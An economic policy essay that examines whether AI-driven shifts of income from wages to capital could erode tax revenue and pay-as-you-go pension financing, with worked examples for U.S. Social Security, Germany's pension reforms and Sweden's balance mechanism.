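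The actuaries treat AI in these projections as a possible source of productivity growth. They note an emerging consensus that it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, but no consensus on how much it will raise productivity or for how long. If it does help, they expect it to lift growth from its recent lower rates to the 1.63 percent a year they already assume. They don't mention AI in their explanations for the labor share and the taxable ratio. This omission seems hard to justify, since a technology that raised productivity by replacing workers could also lower the labor share. Even if the wage bill didn't fall, AI could reduce taxable payroll by concentrating pay among a few people who earn more than the ceiling.

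### Robots, computers and tax revenue in Europe

Few researchers have directly studied whether earlier automation reduced tax revenue. The main attempt is *Automation and taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2024), which covers 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. It measures automation by the number of industrial robots and the amount of information and communication technology (ICT) capital, each per hour worked. It tests how these measures relate to tax revenue, wages, profits and output, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

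Their framework compares the work lost to machines with the work created by new tasks and by the extra demand that cheaper production brings. The effect on revenue depends on this balance and on how heavily a country taxes labor, capital and goods.

Before 2008, countries that adopted more robots tended to have lower total tax revenue, capital tax revenue, labor income, capital income and output. These associations weakened from 2008 on. ICT had a weak but more persistent negative association with total revenue and with taxes on goods. Hötte and colleagues conclude that worries about public budgets look short-sighted if they are based only on the early phase of a technology, because new jobs seem to make up for the losses later.

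We would expect automation to reduce taxes on labor rather than capital, but the way the study classifies taxes may explain why it finds a fall in capital taxes. In 2016, "labor" taxes in the 19 countries averaged 11.8 percent of GDP and "capital" taxes 13.3 percent. By the OECD's figures for 2023, social contributions alone came to about 11 percent of GDP in the same countries, and personal income tax to another 9 percent. The labor category therefore seems to contain little besides contributions, and most income tax on wages seems to count as a tax on capital. If so, some of the reported fall in capital taxes may be a fall in taxes on wages.

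Hötte and colleagues also hold labor and capital income constant when they estimate automation's effect on tax revenue, at least in a draft they circulated in 2022. This excludes the channel that matters most for a welfare state, in which automation lowers wages and lower wages bring in less tax. Their own estimates suggest that the link between wages and tax revenue is strong, since a 10 percent larger wage bill went with about 6 percent more total tax revenue.

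The weaker results after 2007 are hard to interpret too. There are fewer observations (171, compared with 224 for the earlier period), and the financial crisis and the tax reforms that followed it could hide an effect. Countries may also have adopted robots in response to economic conditions that affected their revenue directly. To address this, the researchers predicted adoption from other countries' imports of robots and ICT, but the predictions were weak. Some of the ICT results changed between versions. The draft reported a shift in taxation from capital to labor before 2008, while the published summary emphasizes lower total revenue and lower taxes on goods.

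I therefore take the study as modest evidence that robots and computers did no lasting visible damage to European budgets. It provides little evidence about the effects of a collapse in the labor share, because its data end in 2016 and Europe didn't experience one.

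## Would faster growth make up for a smaller labor share?

The American labor share has fallen since 2000, but slowly enough that ordinary growth has kept total wages rising. If AI lowered the share much faster, it would probably also speed up growth, and whether tax revenue from wages rose or fell would depend on which effect was larger.

### The break-even rule

A government that taxes labor income at a constant rate collects that rate times the labor share times output. Its revenue therefore changes as follows:

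new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new labor share ÷ old labor share) × (new output ÷ old output).

Revenue falls only if this product is less than 1, meaning that the labor share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. In the growth case, the share halves while output doubles, so revenue stays the same. In the shrinking-payroll case, output grows by a quarter, which would make up for a fall in the share from 60 to 48 percent but not a fall to 30 percent.

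When annual changes are small, the wage bill stops growing if the labor share falls by about the same percentage as output rises. The Congressional Budget Office expects the American economy to grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year, according to Third Way, a think tank. At that rate, a labor share of 57 percent would have to fall by about one percentage point a year to keep the wage bill flat. The official share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000.

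The rule also works for nominal growth, which includes inflation. But inflation doesn't help a government pay pensions that rise with prices, since it raises costs along with revenue. Growth after inflation is a better guide to what the revenue can buy.

Even extremely fast growth might only just make up for a smaller labor share. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, model three scenarios for the United States. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32 percent higher than it would be without AI and growing by 15 percent a year, but the labor share has fallen from 60 to 45 percent. Total wages, and the revenue from a flat tax on them, would therefore be about 1 percent lower than without AI (1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99).

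A progressive income tax might do worse, because in the same scenario wages in cognitive occupations, which include managers and professionals, are 11.5 percent lower than without AI. Wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher. The result also depends on the short horizon. In the model, investors can't add capital quickly enough before 2030 to keep its returns down. Over a longer period they could, and more of the gains would go to wages.

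### ITIF's thresholds

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, thinks the labor share is very unlikely to fall far enough to reduce tax revenue. In May 2026, ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* presented a simple model that starts with a labor share of 57 percent and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion. Revenue would drop below that level only if the share fell to about 52 percent after one year, 47 percent after two or 21 percent after ten.

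Under the break-even rule, output would have to grow by more than 10 percent a year to make up for a fall in the labor share from 57 to 21 percent in a decade. But ITIF used the average growth rate of American GDP from 2004 to 2024, about 4.5 percent a year including inflation. ITIF's threshold is so low because it is based on total tax revenue, while the rule concerns only revenue from labor.

In ITIF's model, taxes on labor initially provide about 57 percent of revenue and other taxes provide 43 percent. ITIF assumes that the other taxes grow with GDP. After ten years GDP is 55 percent higher, so the other taxes bring in two thirds of the original revenue. A labor share of 21 percent is enough for labor taxes to supply the remaining third.

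The table shows how far the labor share could fall before revenue dropped below its starting level, using both tests and both growth rates.

| What must not fall | Annual growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, as ITIF published it | About 4.5%, with inflation | 52% | 47% | 21% |
| Revenue from labor | 4.5%, with inflation | 54.5% | 52.2% | 36.7% |
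| Total revenue, by ITIF's method | 1.8%, after inflation | 55.2% | 53.5% | 40.7% |
| Revenue from labor | 1.8%, after inflation | 56.0% | 55.0% | 47.7% |

At an ordinary real growth rate, labor taxes would buy less after ten years if the labor share fell by more than about 9 points. A fall of that size would be more than twice as fast as the American decline since 2000, but far short of a collapse. Slower growth also weakens ITIF's claim that a sudden drop would do only temporary damage. After a one-time fall in the share from 57 to 52 percent, labor tax revenue would recover in about two years at 4.5 percent growth, but in about five years at 1.8 percent.

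ITIF's model assumes no additional tax on income that moves from workers to owners, which overstates the loss of tax revenue. But its 17 percent tax rate on labor appears to be the OECD's average income tax rate for a worker on average pay. That rate understates the loss because it leaves out payroll taxes, although ITIF's article is meant to answer fears about payroll tax revenue in particular.

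### If spending grows with the economy

ITIF asks whether revenue would fall below its current level, which is a weak test for a growing country. If spending rises in line with output, revenue has to stay constant as a share of output. Revenue from labor as a share of output is the tax rate times the labor share, so growth doesn't change it. With a 25 percent tax on labor income, each 10-point fall in the labor share reduces revenue by 2.5 percent of GDP, and only taxes on other income can make up the loss.

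American history suggests that spending tends to keep up with economic growth. Dynan and colleagues report that federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades. The same is true of the nondefense spending that Congress sets each year, and of spending on benefit programs other than Social Security and the main health programs. Defense spending has shown no trend over the past three decades. Median personal income has risen by more than half in fifty years, after inflation, yet there is still little public support for raising taxes or cutting benefits.

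In the mildest of their four projections, AI raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by half a percentage point a year. After 30 years, GDP is 16 percent higher than in the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, and federal debt is lower by 39 percent of GDP. Of those 39 points, 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. The other 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. If Congress raised spending to keep it at its usual share of GDP, most of the improvement would disappear.

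ITIF's best reply is that most workers who lose their jobs to AI will find new ones, as workers did after earlier technological changes, so the labor share won't keep falling. By its measure, the share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, despite the spread of computers and the internet. If the share stays in that range, spending that grows with GDP poses no special problem.

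The long record is good evidence against assuming a collapse. It is weaker evidence against a gradual decline, since 57 percent is the bottom of ITIF's range. Re-employment doesn't rule out a decline either, because people can keep working while profits grow faster than pay. The official American share reached a record low in 2026 even though total hours worked were still rising slightly.

### How much tax the owners of capital pay

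When income moves from workers to owners, governments lose revenue from some taxes and gain it from others. The net effect depends mainly on the labor-capital tax gap, which is the effective tax rate on labor income minus the effective rate on capital income.

Dynan and colleagues' scenarios show how much this gap could matter. The changes in debt in the table are relative to a baseline in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

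| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Change in debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | −39 |
| 2 | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, through labor and capital | −49 |
| 3 | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth, through labor and capital | −49 |
| 4 | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | −49 |
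| Variant of 4 | 1 point | 6% | Richest fifth, through labor and capital | −94 |

Debt falls further in scenario 2 than in scenario 1 because richer households pay a larger share of their income in tax. In 2022, the richest fifth of households paid an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. These rates combine income, payroll, corporate and excise taxes.

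Scenario 4 has twice as much extra productivity growth as scenario 2 but reduces debt by the same amount, because Dynan and colleagues apply a rate of only 15 percent to the additional income. They arrive at this rate in four steps:

1. Returns on new investment that only just cover the cost of funding face a tax rate of about 10 percent. This is a rough average of 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings.
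2. Profits above that level, and returns on existing assets, face the 21 percent corporate tax and then an effective capital gains tax of about 9 percent on what remains. Together these come to 28 percent.
3. Half of the new capital income falls into each category, which gives an average of 19 percent.
4. An allowance for tax evasion reduces this to 15 percent.

If the extra income went to both labor and capital in the richest fifth, the 25.9 percent rate would apply, and debt would end up lower relative to GDP than it is today. By the thirtieth year GDP is 35 percent above the baseline, so the difference between the two rates is worth almost 3 percent of GDP a year.

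The third step is the least certain. If AI's profits came almost entirely from market power, the tax rate would be close to 28 percent before evasion, and the shift to capital would cost the government little. If competition reduced profits to the cost of funding, the rate would be about 10 percent, and the government would lose more than Dynan and colleagues estimate.

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, builds four scenarios around the same uncertainty. The scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell their services at cost. Price and Suresh apply this framework to a hypothetical economy in which AI replaces all human labor, and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of workers.

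If AI companies charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profits. Price and Suresh find that Congress would have to roughly double corporate tax rates to raise as much from those profits as it did from the wages. If companies sell AI at cost, competitors can undercut many existing firms, and both wages and profits shrink. Consumers benefit from lower prices, but the government has less income to tax. GDP in money terms could fall even if the economy produced as much as before. This would make existing government debt harder to repay, because a fall in prices doesn't reduce what the government owes.

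Labor income provides about two thirds of federal revenue, according to the RAND brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* by Price, Martineau and Wenger (2026). This seems more accurate than the 84 percent that Price and Suresh reported earlier for RAND, using 2024 revenue, because they counted all individual income and payroll taxes as taxes on labor, and part of the individual income tax falls on capital income. The 2026 brief also estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with highly paid workers hit hardest. The Treasury would lose more revenue from their jobs than from the same number of jobs with average pay.

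In a July 2026 model by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, a shift of income toward capital roughly halves the federal revenue gained from faster growth, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*. That reduction is proportionally about as large as the one in Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario. With rapid AI progress, GDP grows 3.3 percent a year while the labor share falls, and federal revenue is $216 billion higher in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. The added revenue equals about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the Congressional Budget Office projects for that year.

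Headline tax rates alone don't explain these results. The top income tax rate is 37 percent. When a company pays the 21 percent corporate tax and passes the rest to a shareholder who pays the top capital gains rate of 23.8 percent, the two taxes together take almost 40 percent of the profit. But capital is easier to shield from tax than wages, because owners can delay selling shares and because retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold much of the stock. Changing the rules that allow this could therefore matter as much as raising rates.

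### Support for displaced workers and profits abroad

Estimates also differ because some models include the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues assume current policy stays in place and don't estimate the additional means-tested benefits that displaced workers would claim. The Budget Lab includes support for displaced workers in separate projections from May 2026, described in Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*. In those projections, productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade.

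| Budget Lab scenario | Federal debt in 2035, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Surge, with full employment | 100.3 |
| Surge, with fewer people in the labor force and support of $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108 |
| Surge, with fewer people in the labor force and support of $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112 |

The lower amount is similar to current unemployment benefits, and the higher one to the average retirement benefit. Job losses and generous support together offset about two thirds of the improvement in debt, so debt is still lower than it would be without the productivity surge.

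Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, reach a similar conclusion with a broader list of costs. They find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP within ten years. More than half of this gain could disappear if AI also shifted income to capital, pushed people out of work, raised interest rates, started an arms race and helped people live longer, which would mean more years of pensions and health care. Of the model's assumptions, GDP growth has by far the largest effect on deficits.

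All these estimates concern the United States, which is home to many of the leading AI companies and can tax them. Most other countries may do worse. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a study by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues for the Windfall Trust, simulates an average OECD country under six scenarios. Tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower. Adding fairly modest support for displaced workers brings the net fiscal loss to 28 percent in the worst scenario.

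They give three reasons why growth might not produce revenue. Countries tax capital income more lightly than wages, foreign companies may book the profits elsewhere, and consumers may receive some of the gains as cheaper or free services. The second reason probably explains much of the difference from the American results. If a German insurer replaced its claims staff with software from California, Germany would lose the payroll contributions, and much of the money once spent on wages could leave the country as license fees. Germany would gain only if the insurer kept some of the savings as taxable profit, or if lower premiums left its customers more to spend on things Germany taxes.

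The studies also assume labor shocks of very different sizes. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, workers who keep their jobs earn what they would have earned without AI, so total labor income ends up at most about 6 percent below a baseline that grows for 30 years. RAND's scenario of full displacement removes labor income altogether. Price and Suresh also emphasize that households pay for most of their spending out of wages, so job losses would reduce businesses' sales and the taxes those businesses pay. Dynan and colleagues mention a possible shortage of demand but don't model it.

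None of these studies shows that growth would protect revenue in a true collapse. The more optimistic American results depend on wages continuing to grow or falling only modestly, and on Congress letting many programs shrink relative to the economy.

### Why a pension fund can fail while the budget improves

Debt projections combine all of a government's revenue and spending, but a contribution-financed pension fund usually has only the revenue earmarked for it. If income moves from wages to profits, the fund loses revenue while the rest of the budget gains it.

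The shrinking-payroll case shows how this could happen. Suppose the fund still collects a 20 percent charge on wages and pays pensions of 12. The general budget taxes all other income at 15 percent, the rate Dynan and colleagues use for capital, and spends 6 on everything else. Spending stays constant after inflation.

| | Start | Shrinking-payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Pension fund revenue | 12 | 7.5 |
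| Pensions | 12 | 12 |
| **Pension fund balance** | 0 | −4.5 |
| General revenue | 6 | 13.1 |
| Other spending | 6 | 6 |
| **General budget balance** | 0 | 7.1 |
| **Combined balance** | 0 | 2.6 |

The government as a whole has a surplus, yet the fund can pay less than two thirds of its pensions. A real government couldn't tax all of this other income, but the combined balance could improve even at a somewhat lower tax rate.

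Rising inequality among workers can have the same effect. In Dynan and colleagues' second scenario, the richest fifth receive all the additional pay, much of it above the ceiling for Social Security tax. Social Security therefore collects less payroll tax than if everyone had shared the gains. Income tax revenue rises because those earners face higher rates, and federal debt falls by 10 points more than in the first scenario.

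A government can solve this problem by transferring general revenue to the fund, as Germany already does to some extent. In the United States, Social Security can pay benefits only from its trust funds, so Congress would have to pass a law to provide the money. Dynan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on general revenue would undermine the idea that workers have earned their benefits, an idea that has helped protect the program politically.

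## What happens to pay-as-you-go contributions when payrolls shrink?

A pay-as-you-go pension fund with no reserves and no money from general taxes can pay out only what it collects. In any year, therefore,

contribution rate × wage bill = average pension × number of pensioners.

The wage bill is the average wage times the number of workers, so this is the same as

contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (number of pensioners ÷ number of workers).

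Suppose the average pension is half the average wage and there are 40 pensioners for every 100 workers. The fund must then collect contributions equal to 20 percent of wages, the starting rate in the worked cases.

Pension forecasts usually focus on aging. The Social Security Administration explains rising costs in the United States by the ratio of beneficiaries to workers, which it expects to reach 54 per 100 by 2085, up from 38 in 2025. AI could have a similar effect by shrinking payrolls, even in a population that wasn't aging.

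In the growth case, a 20 percent contribution rate still covers pensions of 12. In the shrinking-payroll case, it raises only 7.5, or 62.5 percent of the promised pensions. If the wage bill fell because jobs disappeared, 40 pensioners would depend on 62.5 workers. If everyone kept their job at lower pay, the average pension would rise from 50 to 80 percent of the average wage. Either way, paying full pensions would require a contribution rate of 32 percent.

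### Three ways to close the gap

A government can raise contributions, reduce pensions or bring in money from other taxes. The table shows how large each change would have to be in the shrinking-payroll case, assuming that wages and jobs don't respond.

| | Charge on wages | Pensions paid | Subsidy from other taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher contributions only | 32% | 12 | 0 |
| Lower pensions only | 20% | 7.5 | 0 |
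| Subsidy only | 20% | 12 | 4.5 |
| An equal part from each | 24% | 10.5 | 1.5 |

Raising the retirement age is a way of cutting pensions, since people collect them for fewer years. To close the whole gap this way, the government would have to remove three of every eight pensioners from the rolls. Those people would need jobs, and in an economy that had lost jobs to AI, many would end up on unemployment benefits instead.

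The subsidy would cost about 5 percent of all income other than wages. That seems manageable only if the subsidy doesn't itself depend on wages. Luxembourg raised its total contribution rate from 24 to 25.5 percent in January 2026, according to the Luxembourg government (2025). Workers, employers and the state each pay 8.5 percent of earnings. The state's third comes from its general budget, but because it is a percentage of earnings, it would shrink along with payrolls when the fund needed it most.

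### Do higher contributions speed up automation?

Raising the charge could also shrink the wage bill further by making workers more expensive to employ. A worker who earns 100 and pays a 20 percent charge takes home 80. If the charge rises to 32 percent and take-home pay stays at 80, the employer has to pay almost 118. A machine that does the same job for 110 is then cheaper than the worker. But if the employer still pays 100, the worker takes home 68 and the machine remains more expensive.

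Whether higher contributions lead employers to automate more therefore depends on who bears them. If they come entirely out of wages, as American actuaries assume for employers' payments, employers have no extra reason to automate. But minimum wages and collective agreements limit how far take-home pay can fall, and some people would stop working rather than accept much less. Employers would probably bear part of a large increase for at least several years.

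*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and equipment and software at about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. In the paper's model, this difference leads firms to automate tasks that machines do barely better than people, which reduces employment and adds little output. Moving to the model's optimal tax rates would raise employment by about 4 percent and the labor share by about 0.8 percentage points. That increase in the labor share is small next to the 30-point fall in the worked cases, so taxes on labor might hasten a collapse but are unlikely to cause one.

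Later evidence casts some doubt on the mechanism. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), Curtis, Garrett and colleagues studied an American tax break that let companies write off new equipment faster. Manufacturing plants that benefited more from it invested more, but they also hired more workers, because cheaper equipment lowered their costs and they expanded. This is reassuring about tax breaks for ordinary machinery, but less so about higher payroll charges, which raise a firm's costs and so would be more likely to make it contract than expand. Software that can do most of an office job may also replace workers more readily than factory equipment did.

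How much this matters depends on how strongly employment responds. ZEW, a German economic research institute, cites a 2008 estimate that each additional percentage point of social contributions can eliminate up to 100,000 jobs, about 0.3 percent of the German jobs subject to contributions today. If each extra point reduced the wage bill by 0.3 percent in the shrinking-payroll case, the contribution rate would have to rise to about 33 percent instead of 32.

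Contributions could not close the gap if the wage bill responded much more strongly to the contribution rate. If each point added to the rate reduced the wage bill by 3 percent, revenue would peak at about 8, at a rate of about 27 percent, and never reach the 12 needed. Closing the gap becomes impossible once the response exceeds about 1.2 percent per point, four times the German estimate. It is uncertain whether AI would make the response that strong, but an estimate from 2008 can't rule it out.

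ZEW warns that Germany's combined contributions for pensions, health, long-term care and unemployment could exceed 50 percent of pay by 2035, even without a fall in the labor share.

### How people without jobs lose pension rights

A worker who loses a job stops contributing right away, but the fund saves money only decades later, when the gap in that person's contribution record reduces their pension.

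American Social Security generally requires about ten years of covered work to qualify for a retirement pension. It averages a worker's 35 highest years of earnings, adjusted for wage growth, and counts missing years as zero. Under the formula for people turning 62 in 2026, a worker who averaged $5,000 a month for 35 years would get a full pension of about $2,350 a month. With 25 such years and ten without work, the pension would be about $1,890. The pension falls by about a fifth, while average earnings over the 35 years fall by more than a quarter, because the formula replaces a larger share of low earnings.

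Germany's formula gives less protection of this kind. Pensions there are roughly proportional to lifetime contributory earnings, and even 45 years of full-time work at the minimum wage doesn't earn a pension above the official subsistence level, according to the government's pension commission (Alterssicherungskommission 2026). A supplement can lift such a pension above that level, but it requires 33 years of contributions or other qualifying periods. People with shorter records may have to claim means-tested support. The commission cites estimates that 40 to 70 percent of those entitled to this support don't claim it.

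A pending reform would further tighten the rule that lets Germans with 45 qualifying years retire early without a deduction. From 2029, only years spent working, caring for relatives or raising children would count toward the 45, and years of unemployment would not, according to the labor ministry (BMAS) fact sheet *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft* (2026).

Suppose that, in the worked case, three eighths of all jobs disappear for good, and the people who would have held them never build up a contribution record. For the first few decades the fund falls short by 4.5 a year, because it still owes pensions to people who worked before the change. Once the next generation retires, the fund owes only 7.5 a year and balances again with a 20 percent charge, but only because three eighths of retirees get no pension from it.

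### American Social Security

Payroll taxes supplied 91.3 percent of Social Security's revenue in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). Most of the rest came from interest on its reserves and income tax on benefits. The program has two trust funds, one for retirees and survivors and a smaller one for disabled workers. The law limits both to paying benefits and administrative costs. Once a fund's reserves run out, it can pay out only what it takes in.

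According to the Social Security Administration, Social Security received $1,449 billion in 2025 and spent $1,609 billion, leaving reserves of $2,561 billion. The Trustees expect the retirement fund to run out in the last quarter of 2032. Revenue would then cover 78 percent of scheduled benefits, so retirees would face an automatic cut of 22 percent, according to *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits. If Congress let the retirement fund use the disability fund's money, the two together would last until 2034, and the cut would be 17 percent. The Congressional Budget Office also expects the retirement fund to run out in 2032, but projects a larger average cut of 28 percent in the years that follow.

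The Trustees' forecast, which has little to do with AI, puts the average shortfall over 75 years at 4.42 percent of taxable payroll, up from 3.82 percent in the previous year's report. The shortfall grew because the Trustees now assume lower birth rates and less immigration, and because a 2025 tax law reduced the income tax that retirees pay on their benefits. More optimistic wage forecasts offset a small part of the increase.

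For 2026, the Trustees expect costs of 15.37 percent of taxable payroll and revenue, excluding interest, of 12.91 percent. A smaller taxable payroll would add to this shortfall. The table shows roughly what would happen if benefits stayed the same.

| Taxable payroll compared with the 2026 projection | Cost, % of payroll | Part of costs that revenue covers |
|---|---|---|
| As projected | 15.4 | 84% |
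| 10% smaller | 17.1 | 76% |
| 37.5% smaller, as in the shrinking-payroll case | 24.6 | 52% |

Current reserves equal about a year and a half of spending. In the last row's scenario, they would last a little over three years, and benefits would then have to fall by almost half unless Congress acted.

Congress has been slow to close even the existing gap. Raising the payroll tax by 4.25 percentage points in 2026 would keep the combined program solvent for 75 years, as would cutting all benefits by about 25 percent. If Congress waits until 2034, the tax increase would have to be 4.9 points or the cut almost 29 percent.

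Social Security's benefit formula would slowly correct for a fall in wages, because new pensions follow average pay. Suppose average pay dropped by 37.5 percent at once in the shrinking-payroll case, and everyone kept their job. New retirees would get smaller pensions, but existing retirees' pensions would not change. If new retirees replaced existing ones evenly over 20 years, pension spending would fall gradually from 12 to 7.5. The shortfalls over those years would total 45, more than a third of a year's output.

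The formula would work much less well if people lost their jobs instead, because average pay wouldn't fall. If low-paid jobs disappeared first, average pay would rise, and new pensions would rise with it.

### Germany's contributions and its stalled reform

German workers and employers split a pension contribution of 18.6 percent of pay. The pension commission, which reported in June 2026, describes a trilemma between the contribution rate, the pension level and the federal subsidy. The pension level is a standard pension as a percentage of average pay, after social contributions but before tax. Without reform, the commission expects contributions to rise and the pension level to fall:

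| | 2026 | 2031 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution rate | 18.6% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Pension level | 48% | 48% | 46.4% | 46.1% |

These projections are about aging, and earlier ones were too pessimistic. According to BMAS, the contribution rate was expected to rise after 2007 but fell from 19.9 to 18.6 percent because more women worked and more workers came from abroad. A shrinking payroll would undo the benefit the system got from this payroll growth.

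The federal government already pays the pension system a large subsidy, about €84 billion in 2023. Benefits that members hadn't fully paid for through contributions, such as credits for raising children, cost between €68 billion and €124 billion that year, depending on the definition. On the broader definition, contributors paid about €40 billion that might have come from general taxes. The commission wants taxpayers to pay in full for benefits that serve society as a whole, and it opposes any cap on federal money.

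The government instead plans to cut the subsidy by €4 billion and reduce the contributions paid for people who look after relatives, according to the employers' association BDA (2026). Together, these measures would save money in the federal budget but raise the contribution rate by 0.3 points, making labor more expensive.

The Alterssicherungskommission also considered and rejected charging contributions on rents and capital income. It argued that the pension system replaces earnings that stop at retirement, while rents and dividends usually continue. If the extra contributions earned extra pensions, the system would collect more money at first but owe more in pensions later. If they didn't, they would amount to a tax that only insured people paid. The German Council of Economic Experts' *Social insurance under pressure to reform* (2026) likewise calls such contributions inappropriate for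 insurance that replaces wages.

This is a good argument for keeping social insurance tied to earnings, but that tie would leave the system short of revenue if earnings became a much smaller part of the economy. General taxes would then have to make up the difference. The commission's proposal to bring in self-employed people could lower the contribution rate by about half a percentage point for a time, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the new members would eventually claim pensions too.

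In July 2026 the coalition promised in the federal government's economic program, *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung*, to turn the commission's proposals into law by the end of the year. No law has followed yet. In December, after months of disputes over early retirement, the coalition postponed the cabinet's decision to 2027, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Rentenpaket wird verschoben*. In one poll, 69 percent opposed abolishing deduction-free early retirement for people with 45 qualifying years.

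The coalition still plans to start a new funded pension in January 2028. Workers and employers would pay an extra 0.5 percent of earnings at first and 2 percent later, and the system would invest the money. At the full rate, contributions would total about €35 billion a year by 2031, or 0.8 percent of GDP, according to Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. Members would get some return from capital, which would help if profits grew faster than wages. But the contributions would still come from payrolls, and they would add to labor costs for many years before the scheme paid much in pensions. WSI (2026), a research institute close to the trade unions, expects the total pension contribution to reach 22.1 percent in 2032 with the new scheme and 20.4 percent without it.

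Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Social Reforms in the AI Transformation*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy (cep), argue that participants in this debate underestimate AI. They put the shortfall across all of Germany's social insurance at more than €50 billion in 2027. AI isn't the cause of this shortfall, but they expect it to widen the gap in the long term by moving income from wages to capital. They think the early effects will be hard to see because companies will hire fewer beginners before they lay off many people.

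They want the pension reform to include a legally binding trigger. The government would regularly check whether AI was changing the labor share and the contribution base, and a review would start automatically if either moved past a set threshold. Kullas says that without a mechanism like this, the reform is "built on sand as soon as the wage share shifts".

A trigger of this kind could give politicians an earlier warning, but it wouldn't by itself raise any money or change any pension. Germany already has a similar rule, which requires the government to propose measures if it expects the contribution rate to exceed 22 percent by 2031. The choice of indicator would also matter, because the labor share depends heavily on how statisticians treat depreciation and self-employment. The ratio of contributory earnings to GDP would be a more direct measure of the base on which the system can charge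 contributions.

### Rules that adjust pensions automatically

Some pension systems go further than a review and change benefits by formula when their finances weaken. Germany has used a mild version, called the sustainability factor. Each year's pension increase starts from the growth in average pay, and the system then multiplies it by

1 + α × (1 − new ratio of pensioners to contributors ÷ old ratio).

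With α at 0.25, pensioners bear roughly a quarter of the cost of a rising ratio. Contributors and the federal government bear the rest. If three eighths of contributors lost their jobs, the ratio would rise by 60 percent and the factor would be 0.85. In the shrinking-payroll case, this would reduce pensions from 12 to 10.2, and the contribution rate would have to rise from 20 to about 27 percent. The commission wants to raise α to 0.33, which would reduce pensions to about 9.6 and hold the contribution rate to about 26 percent. (Another part of the German formula, which slows pension growth when contributions rise, would shift somewhat more of the cost to pensioners.)

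In practice, the factor would do less than this. German law forbids outright cuts, so the system could only freeze pensions and let inflation reduce their value. With prices and pay both rising by 2 percent a year, a freeze would take about eight years to reduce their value by 15 percent. Parliament has also overridden the factor since 2018 to keep the pension level at 48 percent, and the factor won't apply again until after 2031.

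The commission unanimously rejected linking existing pensions to prices instead. A price link would save money when wages grow faster than prices, but if prices grew faster than wages, pensions would grow faster than the fund's revenue.

Sweden has a much stronger rule. Since the reforms of the 1990s, most of its earnings-related pension has come from notional accounts, which record a person's contributions and credit them with a rate of return, although the money itself goes to current pensioners. Normally, that return follows growth in average income. Average income can hold up while the number of workers falls, so the system also calculates a balance ratio each year:

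balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer funds) ÷ pension liability.

The contribution asset is a year's contributions multiplied by the average time between paying a contribution and receiving the pension it earns, about 30 years. The buffer funds hold past surpluses. If the ratio falls below 1, the system multiplies the normal indexation by it, so accounts and pensions grow more slowly or shrink. When the ratio recovers, faster indexation makes up for the earlier losses.

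The financial crisis of 2008 reduced the value of the buffer funds and pushed the ratio down to about 0.967. Parliament then changed the calculation to use a three-year average of the funds' value, which raised the ratio to 0.983. Pensions from the system still fell by 3.0 percent in 2010 and 4.3 percent in 2011. They rose in the next two years, then fell by 2.7 percent in 2014. Parliament also cut pensioners' taxes to offset part of the loss.

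For example, a system with no buffer funds might collect contributions of 12, which support a liability of 360 over 30 years. If contributions fall to 7.5 because jobs disappear, the contribution asset falls to 225 and the balance ratio to 0.625, so pensions would have to fall by 37.5 percent, to 7.5. If contributions fall by the same amount because average pay falls, normal indexation produces the same cut without the balance ratio. Sweden later changed its rules to apply only a third of the balance ratio's deviation from 1 each year. Pensions would then fall to 10.5 in the first year, and the system would have to borrow or use reserves to cover the gap.

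The Swedish rule keeps the system solvent without raising contributions, so it doesn't make labor more expensive. But pensioners bear the entire loss, even though output has risen by a quarter. Sweden also pays a minimum pension from general taxes, and many more people would depend on it.

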